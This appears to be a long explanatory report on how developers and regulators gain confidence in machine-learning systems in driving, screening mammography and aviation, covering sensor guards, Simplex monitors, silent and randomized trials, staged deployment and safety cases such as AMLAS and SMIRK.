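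According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that the ambiguity created by conflicting sensor readings is more dangerous than relying on cameras alone. The objection has some force. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 percent of obstacles and each report a false obstacle in 1 percent of clear scenes, with independent errors. The system then needs a rule for combining their readings.

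| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed (percent) | False alarms in clear scenes (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 | 1 |
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| Both sensors report an obstacle | 1.99 | 0.01 |

Either rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A more sophisticated system can weigh each sensor by its reliability in the current conditions, but developers then have to assure that calculation too. The Uber car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, but still failed to use what they detected.

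However, removing a sensor removes both its conflicts with other sensors and the evidence of those conflicts. If glare hides a vehicle from a camera-only system, no other sensor can reveal the error. According to 快科技, Musk has also said that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available at the time.

The Tesla investigation has not settled this dispute. NHTSA alleges that the system fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, and a camera-only car that recognised poor visibility early enough could slow down or hand over control. But the case for a second kind of sensor is strong in glare, which is a known weakness of cameras but not of radar. Developers would still have to measure how much the second sensor reduces joint failures in each condition.

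### Emergency brakes and false alarms

A guard can use much simpler perception than the main system because it does not need to identify objects. Automatic emergency braking, for example, only needs to detect that something is in the way. The Volvo braking system that Uber had switched off would probably have prevented the death in Tempe.

Emergency braking covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby report that American Automobile Association tests found existing systems somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. They also present the counterargument that a guard need not account for every cause of an accident, because the only useful responses in the last second are to brake or swerve. But swerving safely requires knowing what is beside the car.

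A more sensitive guard catches more dangers but also brakes needlessly more often. If a car passes 1,000 objects an hour and its guard wrongly brakes for one in 10,000, the car will brake needlessly once every ten hours. If the main system overlooks a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, there will be 1,000 false stops for each collision the guard could prevent. Each false stop adds some risk, perhaps small, of a rear-end collision. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

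Nuclear power stations reduce unnecessary shutdowns by putting an intermediate safety system between normal control and emergency shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A simple emergency guard would detect an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. An intermediate system, with its own learned perception, could treat the object as an obstruction earlier and change lanes. Nobody can fully assure this intermediate system, but it only has to make emergency stops rare enough to be tolerable.

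A further proposal is to use different guards in different settings. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a guard for highways would monitor the road further ahead and reduce speed sooner. Another assured component would then have to recognise the setting and select the right guard.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. When the system approaches an unsafe state, the backup takes over. Perception Simplex extends this to obstacle detection by using a lidar program that groups laser reflections by their geometry, without machine learning. Its designers can prove that it detects any obstacle of height y at distance x if

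y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program.

This limit determines how fast the car can safely drive. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The program is then guaranteed to detect an obstacle half a metre high at up to 30 metres. With a reaction delay of half a second and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car can stop within that distance from about 39 miles per hour. For an obstacle 30 centimetres high, detection is guaranteed only within 10 metres, and the safe speed falls to about 20 miles per hour.

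Perception Simplex can also be too cautious, because it has no lane information and brakes for nearby obstacles even when they are outside the car's lane. Safety standards normally prohibit a verified guard from using output from an unverified network. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) shows when an exception preserves the original guarantee. The guard may use a network's lane boundaries if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. Anything the network's obstacle detection depends on remains prohibited, because a single error in it could cause both the network and its guard to fail.

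The researchers tested this in a simulator by making the driving network ignore a parked obstacle. They ran each set-up ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 | 7 |

No system hit the obstacle in the next lane. The guard with lane information usually released the accelerator instead of braking to a halt. When an obstacle was in the car's own lane, both guards stopped the car and ended the run. In a separate simulation, the guard sent the obstacle's location back to the planning software so it could find another route. The car completed 29 of 39 runs this way.

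The guarantee holds only if the sensors work and obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. It also assumes correct lane detection, which Bansal and colleagues justify by arguing that a car with faulty lane detection would be unsafe anyway. In their driving simulation, however, a single network detected both lane boundaries and obstacles, so snow on the road, for example, might corrupt both outputs at once. The guard could then place an obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake.

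## Can trials and limited deployment supply the missing confidence?

Guards and backup systems depend on assumptions, for instance that snow will not corrupt lane detection and obstacle detection at once. Developers often cannot tell whether these assumptions hold until the system is in use. A trial lets them check under supervision, with the cameras, staff and mix of cases the system will encounter. It can expose problems that stored data leaves out, such as the lack of dark rooms in Thai eye clinics. It can also measure whether patients benefit, which depends partly on what doctors do with the model's answers. A test on stored scans measures only how often the model agrees with the labels.

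### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model processes real patients' data as it arrives, but the staff treating them never see the model's output, so its mistakes harm nobody. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as preparation for randomized trials, which are expensive.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of a child's swollen kidney to predict whether the child will need surgery for a blockage. It had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. The team then ran it silently on 523 new cases from August to December 2020. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it classified every kidney as blocked.

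The new patients were younger, and relatively more of their blockages were on the right, so the team first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which raised the AUC to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUC to about 0.85. In laboratory tests, a different image decoder had lowered a standard classifier's accuracy by about one point, so nobody could have predicted the size of this failure from those results.

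Since the team had used these patients to find the repair, they needed new ones for a fair test. They retrained the model on all the data so far and ran a second silent trial on 711 cases. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.92, depending on whether the model also received age and side. The model detected at least 97 percent of the blocked kidneys, but also flagged almost half of the others. The blocked kidneys came from only 28 children, so the 97 percent figure is uncertain.

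A silent trial cannot show how doctors would respond to a model, but hiding the output from them prevents the model from biasing the evidence. In Toronto, the "correct" answer was whether surgeons operated, so a model that influenced the surgeons would have helped make its own predictions come true.

In driving, too, Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the fact that nothing happens after a car brakes does not show that it needed to brake. Developers can run new software silently while a person drives, so that the software doesn't affect the scene. But if the person brakes when the software would have, developers still have to simulate what would have happened without braking.

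Hospitals also run silent trials in very different ways, and no formal guidance exists for them, according to a review that *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites. A report that a model "passed a silent trial" therefore means little without details of how the trial was run.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in which Transpara, a convolutional network, rated the risk in each examination. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

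Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one arrangement or the other, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. Random assignment makes large groups similar, even in ways nobody recorded, and the researchers counted the cancers that doctors eventually diagnosed. A shortcut in the data therefore could not make the AI group look better.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
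|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (percent) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (percent) | 98.5 | 98.5 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The increase from 73.8 to 80.5 percent was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and false alarms did not increase. Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44.2 percent, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

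Gommers and colleagues mainly tested whether the new arrangement would miss more cancers. They ran a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out that the new method is worse by more than an agreed margin. The margin was 20 percent, or about one additional interval cancer per 2,800 women. The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial showed non-inferiority because the upper limit of 18 percent was below the margin. The confidence interval also includes zero, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

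The trial passed narrowly, despite its size. With a quarter as many women and the same rates, the upper limit of the confidence interval would have been an increase of about 60 percent in interval cancers. The result also depends on the margin, which is a judgement about how much possible harm the saved work would justify. The trial would have failed with a stricter margin of 15 percent.

Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 33 fewer at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm. It would take longer follow-up to tell.

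### How far the result extends

The trial tested radiologists working with version 1.7.0 of Transpara (Hall 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). At least one radiologist still read every examination, so the 80.5 percent does not measure the network alone. Some evidence from elsewhere is consistent with the trial's result. In a Korean study where one radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 5.7 per 1,000 without AI and 6.7 with it (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). But these studies tested different arrangements, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against using its own pooled figure for the Swedish trial, the Korean study and one other trial.

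Even 106,000 women are too few to check rare subgroups. If a type of breast tissue occurs in 1 percent of women, each trial group contained about 530 women with it, with perhaps three cancers found at screening and one interval cancer among them. The network could miss most cancers in such tissue without noticeably changing the overall result.

Interval cancers also take time to appear. Gommers and colleagues published their results in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined, and a developer can release several new versions in that time. A hospital with a newer version or a different scanner cannot assume the result applies to its own setup. It could run a short silent trial on its own equipment before using the system, which would at least catch a failure as large as the one in Toronto.

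### Staged release

Interval cancers are common enough for a randomized trial, affecting almost two women in 1,000. Road deaths are too rare for a carmaker to measure before release, so companies put a few cars on the road and add more if nothing goes wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "bootstrapping" for the argument that limited deployment can build confidence in a system. A system may need to run for 10⁹ hours over its lifetime without a dangerous failure, but its first year may involve only 10⁵ hours. Given strong prior confidence, conservative Bayesian inference lets failure-free hours support confidence in about ten times as many further hours. The first year therefore needs 10⁴ hours of failure-free testing, which ten copies running continuously could complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without a dangerous failure, its hours count as evidence for the next period.

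| Period | Clean hours so far | Hours they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 110,000 | 1.1 million |
| 3 | 1.21 million | 12.1 million |
| 4 | 13.3 million | 133 million |
| 5 | 146 million | 1.46 billion |

The idea came from aviation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes building confidence in an airliner first for six months with a small fleet, then for the next six months with a larger one.

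In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how sure an assessor must already be that a system will never fail before the assessor can be 95 percent confident that it will operate safely in the next period.

| Next period, as a multiple of past clean operation | Prior confidence needed (percent) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93 |
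| 5 | 92 |
| 1 | 82 |
| 0.2 | 50 |
| 0.04 | 7 |

An assessor who starts with 93 percent confidence gains only two percentage points from the clean record. One who starts with 50 percent can extend operation by only a fifth each period, so they would need 64 periods instead of five to get from 10⁴ to 10⁹ hours.

A clean record also covers less time when the fleet is growing. Suppose a clean record supports five times as much further operation. With a constant number of cars, one clean year supports five more years. If the maker instead adds the same number of cars every month, total operation grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times its one-year level √6 ≈ 2.45 years from the start. The clean year then supports only about 17 more months. Bishop and colleagues suggest using such calculations to decide how quickly to raise production.

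### What the argument assumes

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that systems with learned components qualify for the tenfold multiplier. Bishop and colleagues do not expect much prior confidence that a mass-market driverless car will never fail, so they use a weaker claim for early road tests. If a company is 80 percent confident that its car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90 percent confidence in each new period, it can plan for up to three times as much driving as it has already done without an accident. It could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, then keep those nine running for another 4.3 months.

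This approximation works for only about a million kilometres. Beyond that, the company needs stronger evidence from other sources, such as simulation. The initial 80 percent also has to come from such sources.

Conditions must also stay the same. Clean driving in summer does not show how the system will perform in winter, and a single test car cannot cover every region where the fleet will operate. Evidence from one setting can help in another, but the benefit is limited. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 clean scenarios in a new setting gave 84 percent confidence in the system. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raised this to about 90 percent, by which point the gains were levelling off.

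A trial record also applies only if the system stays the same, yet developers of driverless cars update their software often. Bishop and colleagues would still count the record from before an update if the developer can show that the update did not reduce safety. Waymo's school-bus problem, which followed an update, shows why a company cannot assume this.

The record also has to contain enough detail. Suppose a safety monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions, but the log does not record which were needless braking and which were missed dangers. An assessor might try to be cautious by assuming the worse type. Salako and Muhammad show that attempts to use such coarse data cautiously can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

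The argument for expanding deployment fails after a single accident. This is reasonable early on, because one serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is strong evidence that a car does not meet a target of one per 100 million. But a car that just meets this target still has about a 10 percent chance of an accident within its first 10 million kilometres. Bishop and colleagues concede that their method cannot yet distinguish an unlucky safe car from an unsafe one. Ordinary crash statistics can make that distinction after much more driving.

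### Learning from exposure

Suppose a car causes a serious crash once every 100,000 hours on average. At 25 miles per hour, that is nearly twice the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison. The car has a 90 percent chance of completing 10,000 test hours without such a crash, and then a 63 percent chance of causing at least one in the first 100,000 hours after release. Stopping deployment after the first serious crash would prevent many more, but the evidence for stopping would come from a crash that had already injured someone.

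In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman argues that inferring safety from crash-free driving exposes road users to undue risk, and that phased releases do too. He instead proposes bootstrapping on the safety case, expanding deployment only while the reasons for believing the car safe continue to hold. A near miss that contradicts one of those reasons could then halt the expansion before anyone is hurt.

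The objection is stronger for pedestrians because, unlike passengers, they do not choose to encounter a driverless car. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, point out that even in the COVID-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to test a vaccine's safety by releasing it widely. They want developers to tell people that they are part of an experiment, keep existing safeguards in place and report harm more fully. Uber broke the rule about safeguards when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. The rule about consent is the hardest to apply, because a notice on a car gives a pedestrian no practical way to refuse.

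The Swedish trial exposed patients to an unproven arrangement too, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. The researchers also published an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

The main reply to the ethical objection is that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. The model's results suggest that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

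In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier presents two medical comparisons. A neurosurgeon likens driverless cars to a treatment so effective that doctors end the trial early and offer it to everyone. An author of a forthcoming book on driverless cars objects that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would die of cancer anyway. This objection goes too far, since patients die in many drug trials and what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it. But drug trials also have rules for consent, reporting and stopping, which a good average result does not replace.

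The argument that delaying deployment leads to more injuries is strongest for a system with a long driving record. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is roughly right, keeping its cars off the road would have led to hundreds more injury crashes. The argument is weaker for a new system, because nobody yet knows whether it is better than a human driver.

A small first stage also saves almost no lives directly. A hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles cover 5 million miles, over which human drivers would cause about 0.05 deaths. Delay leads to more deaths mainly by postponing the later, larger stages. Safeguards that do not slow the expansion, such as leaving a car's emergency braking on, do not have this effect, so the urgency of saving lives is no reason to remove them.

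## How do safety cases and regulators turn evidence into a decision?

Once developers have results from tests, proofs, monitors and trials, someone has to decide whether the system may go into wider use. In many industries, developers set out the reasoning for that decision in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

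### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000". Evidence is a test report, proof or other record that establishes a fact. An argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim.

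Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 test encounters. By the rule of three, its miss rate in encounters of the same kind is probably below one in 1,000. To conclude that a car with this detector is safe enough, people also need to know that the test encounters resemble those on the road, that the labels are right, that the car runs the same software as the test computer, and that the rest of the system can cope with one miss in 1,000. A safety case treats each of these as a separate claim with its own evidence. Developers usually draw the claims as a tree, with the claim about the whole system at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

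### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a process for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Engineers at the University of York developed it, and Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, report uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace. It has six stages:

1. Engineers work out what the component must do to control the hazards of the whole system. For example, it must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away.
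2. They turn this into requirements that they can measure on the model, such as 93 percent accuracy, whatever the person's pose.
3. They specify what data they need and collect three separate sets, for development, internal testing and final verification. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the model, test it internally and record why they chose this type of network and these settings.
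5. A sufficiently independent team verifies the model by testing it on data that the developers have never had, by proving properties of it, or both.
6. Engineers install the model in the full system, test it in realistic scenarios and record its known errors so that other components can allow for them.

A failure at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the model misses people at dusk, the engineers may need to collect new data or change the requirement. Each stage ends with an argument template, which they fill in with their own evidence.

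AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, which leaves developers to support that claim by other means. It also requires evidence that the test platform resembles the system in use, but gives no template for arguing this.

### A complete example

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed all six stages for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They kept its operational design domain very small. The car drives on a rural road in clear daylight at up to 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed.

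When radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike the training data, so the system treats it as a false alarm from then on and does not brake for it. If the object passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules, the car brakes at full power.

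An independent team tested SMIRK on 208,884 images and counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

| Requirement | Limit (percent) | Detector alone (percent) | With anomaly detector (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | at least 93 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Misses within 50 metres | at most 7 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
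| False detections per image within 80 metres | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 metres | at most 1 | 0.13 | 2.3 |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector corrected this but caused more misses, and SMIRK then exceeded the limit on repeated misses. The written requirement allows at most 1 percent of sequences to contain more than one miss, but 2.3 percent did. In the published results, the team applied a limit of 3 percent instead and concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

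The averages also hide a high miss rate for one of the three simulated people in the test images, a male construction worker. The others were a businesswoman and a child. With the anomaly detector, the number of images in which SMIRK missed the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, out of 69,292. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. He appeared in about 30,700 images at that range, so SMIRK missed him in more than 8 percent of them. The limit was 7 percent, and another requirement was that detection should not depend on appearance. The training images showed only three people, all in casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector may have rejected his work clothes as unfamiliar.

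The team then tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car slowed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second before one collision, but only from 16 to 15.99 before the other. It had about a second before that second impact, and hard braking should have slowed it by several metres per second in that time, so the result needs an explanation. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample, 25 successes would be compatible with a system that fails to brake in about one encounter in nine.

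Borg and colleagues openly describe other gaps:

- The only objects that could cause false alarms were simple shapes such as cones and pyramids, because nothing appears in the simulator unless someone adds it.
- Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared a cruder one.
- The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres.
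- For people partly outside the camera's view, the share detected was 84 percent without the anomaly detector and 78 percent with it.

They also warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case needed 34 items of evidence and documentation even for an almost empty simulated road.

### How one claim can weaken the rest

Borg and colleagues could easily support the claim that their test platform represented the operating environment, because the same simulator served as both. For a real car, this is one of the hardest claims to support, partly because some critical situations are too dangerous to record, as Burton (2019) points out.

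Suppose tests show that a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the developer is 90 percent confident that the test data represent the road. If they do not, the miss rate could be 5 percent. The expected miss rate is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059,

which is almost six times the measured rate. Even a detector that made no errors in the tests would have an expected miss rate of 0.005. More testing on the same kind of data cannot reduce this figure. The developer has to find out whether the data represent the road, or limit the claim to conditions where they do.

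Smaller uncertainties also add up. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) argue that single scores give only partial, indirect evidence about safety. Fraunhofer's *machine learning metrics as indicator for ai safety* gives an example based on their paper, in which the measured recall is 98 percent. Statistical uncertainty lowers the cautious estimate to 96 percent, and uncertainty about the model's calibration lowers it to about 95 percent.

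### Recording reasons for doubt

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason an argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from the evidence to the claim. SMIRK provides an example of each.

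| Defeater | Type | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK misses the construction worker in more than 8 percent of close images. | rebutting | Train on more kinds of clothing, then test on new people. |
| All pedestrians have the same radar signature. | undermining | Use measured signatures and repeat the system tests. |
| Good results in a simulator do not establish safety on a road. | undercutting | Limit the claim to the simulator, or test a real car. |

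*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why each defeater seems plausible, what assumptions it rests on and how badly it could damage the argument. This record matters most when engineers dismiss a defeater. For example, they might dismiss one about a construction worker because the car will never drive near roadworks. If the company later extends the operational design domain to include roadworks, a reviewer can see that this reason no longer holds.

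*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* explains that answering a defeater usually adds claims to the case. If the engineers retrain SMIRK on more kinds of clothing, they need a new claim that it detects people in work clothes, supported by evidence from new images. A reviewer can challenge that claim too, perhaps because all the new clothes come from the same simulator's catalogue.

### Numbers, processes and arguments

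An authority can require that a system meet a numerical target, that its developers follow a certain process, or that they argue the system is safe. Most rules combine these requirements.

| Standard or authority | What it mainly sets | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (malfunctions in cars) | a process, with numerical limits on random hardware failures | voluntary |
| ISO 21448 (insufficient performance in cars) | a process in which the developer chooses and justifies the acceptable risk | voluntary |
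| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in cars) | a process and an argument | voluntary |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | an argument | voluntary |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | numbers for some manoeuvres, and an audited process | binding in countries that apply it |
| US vehicle safety standards | numbers for particular equipment | binding, but manufacturers certify their own cars |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | a process, alongside numerical limits for aircraft systems | guidance for certification |
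| ARP6983/ED-324 (machine learning in aviation) | a process | industry standard |
| US Food and Drug Administration | evidence of performance, with numerical targets that depend on the device | binding |

### Roads

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. In a similar assessment, the SMIRK team considered a missed pedestrian easy to control, because the driver can still brake, and needless braking very hard to control. For the most demanding rating, the standard sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. The standard has no such target for software errors and instead prescribes methods for design, review and testing.

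ISO 21448 is closer to the problem of perception. It has developers test the hazardous scenarios they know about and search for ones they don't, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their data and the assurance argument. UL 4600 is built around the safety case. It lists topics the case must cover and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for safety. It also requires developers to monitor indicators that would show when a claim in the case has become false.

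UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. A national authority must approve such a system before sale. Some of the requirements are very precise. If a slower vehicle cuts in and its movement was visible for long enough, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. This allows for a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds. A track test can show that the car meets this limit in a particular encounter, but not how often its sensors would miss the other vehicle in ordinary traffic. The audit of the manufacturer's safety process has to cover that. The UN forum responsible for these rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader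 regulation for automated driving, whose draft requires a safety case and monitoring after release.

The United States has no comparable approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, but none of these standards tests whether an automated driving system perceives the road well enough in general. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall once a defect appears. Its 2024 rule does set numerical requirements for one function, automatic emergency braking. For example, cars must brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 miles per hour and detect them in both daylight and darkness. The rule's original deadline was September 2029. States can add their own conditions. California, for instance, requires permits for driverless cars.

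A company in the United States can therefore put a driverless car on the road without showing a federal regulator the argument for its safety. This makes it easier to introduce new designs, but regulators may discover a weak claim only after it has led to an incident.

### Aviation

Aircraft makers need approval before an aircraft enters service. Testing cannot demonstrate compliance with the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, so authorities also require a strict development process for the software.

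The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adapting this approach to machine learning. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), EASA's first usable guidance covered systems that assist a human. EASA extended the guidance in 2024 to systems that work in a team with a human, and in November 2025 it proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

EASA calls its process learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data cover them and estimate how well the model's performance will carry over to new data. They verify the model after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. The second check could catch errors from a different image decoder or rounding rule. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have developed ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for the same purpose.

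The approach works best for a limited function, such as finding a runway for a pilot who can also look out of the window. No one has shown that it can justify enough confidence in a neural network whose failure would be catastrophic.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical AI devices before sale. It relies more on measured performance, because diagnostic errors are common enough to measure in a study of a few hundred or a few thousand patients.

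In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. Its maker had tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites, where its sensitivity was 87.2 percent against a target of 85 percent and its specificity was 90.7 percent against a target of 82.5 percent. The system could grade about 96 percent of the patients, a kind of figure that Google's test on stored Thai photographs could not provide.

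Most AI devices face a less demanding test. Their makers show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often using stored images. Lee and colleagues warn that such comparisons are weaker when nobody formally certified the older system. Small losses could also accumulate. If each new device is allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before it, the fifth successor could be ten points less sensitive than the original.

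The FDA can also approve future changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the maker of an X-ray model wants to support a new scanner, for example, the plan might require a test on 1,000 new images and forbid the update if sensitivity falls by more than one percentage point. If the update passes, the maker can release it without a new application. The plan covers only changes that the maker foresaw. A plan that covered new scanners but not new file formats could have missed the failure in the Toronto kidney trial.

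### Criticism and replies

In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases encourage such confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. To counter this, the framework in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires engineers to search systematically for defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how they can do this by building counterclaims and whole counter-cases. For SMIRK, a counter-case might begin with the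 claim that the system is unsafe for roadworkers, which would lead the engineers directly to the 2,600 misses.

In Assurance 2.0, most steps in an argument should be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. The step from "no misses in 3,000 test encounters" to "few misses on the road" is not deductive. To repair it, engineers must add the claim that the test encounters are a fair sample of the road, which makes the weak point visible. They stop searching for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) when they believe that no remaining doubt would change the decision. A team that wants to release its product may make that judgement too soon, so the search should include people with no stake in the result.

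A safety case can also look thorough while nobody checks its substance. SMIRK's safety case had formal inspections, independent testing and 34 items of documentation, but a limit of 1 percent still became 3 percent. Outsiders can find this discrepancy because Borg and colleagues published the requirement and the results, but few companies publish that much. Even in this project, industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most records of who had contributed what. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check safety cases, and that a registry store the approved versions. A regulator could then compare what a company argued before release with what happened afterwards.

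Critics also object to the single confidence figures that decision-makers would like, such as "95 percent confident that the car is safe". Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway (2017) showed that methods for calculating such figures can give implausible results, and *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate the figures to create an illusion of rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that confidence cannot be reduced to one measurement, so assessors should examine the logic, the strength of the evidence and the remaining doubts separately. Assessors can still use probabilities for parts of the case, such as a miss rate in a random sample, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that the engineers overlooked a hazard.

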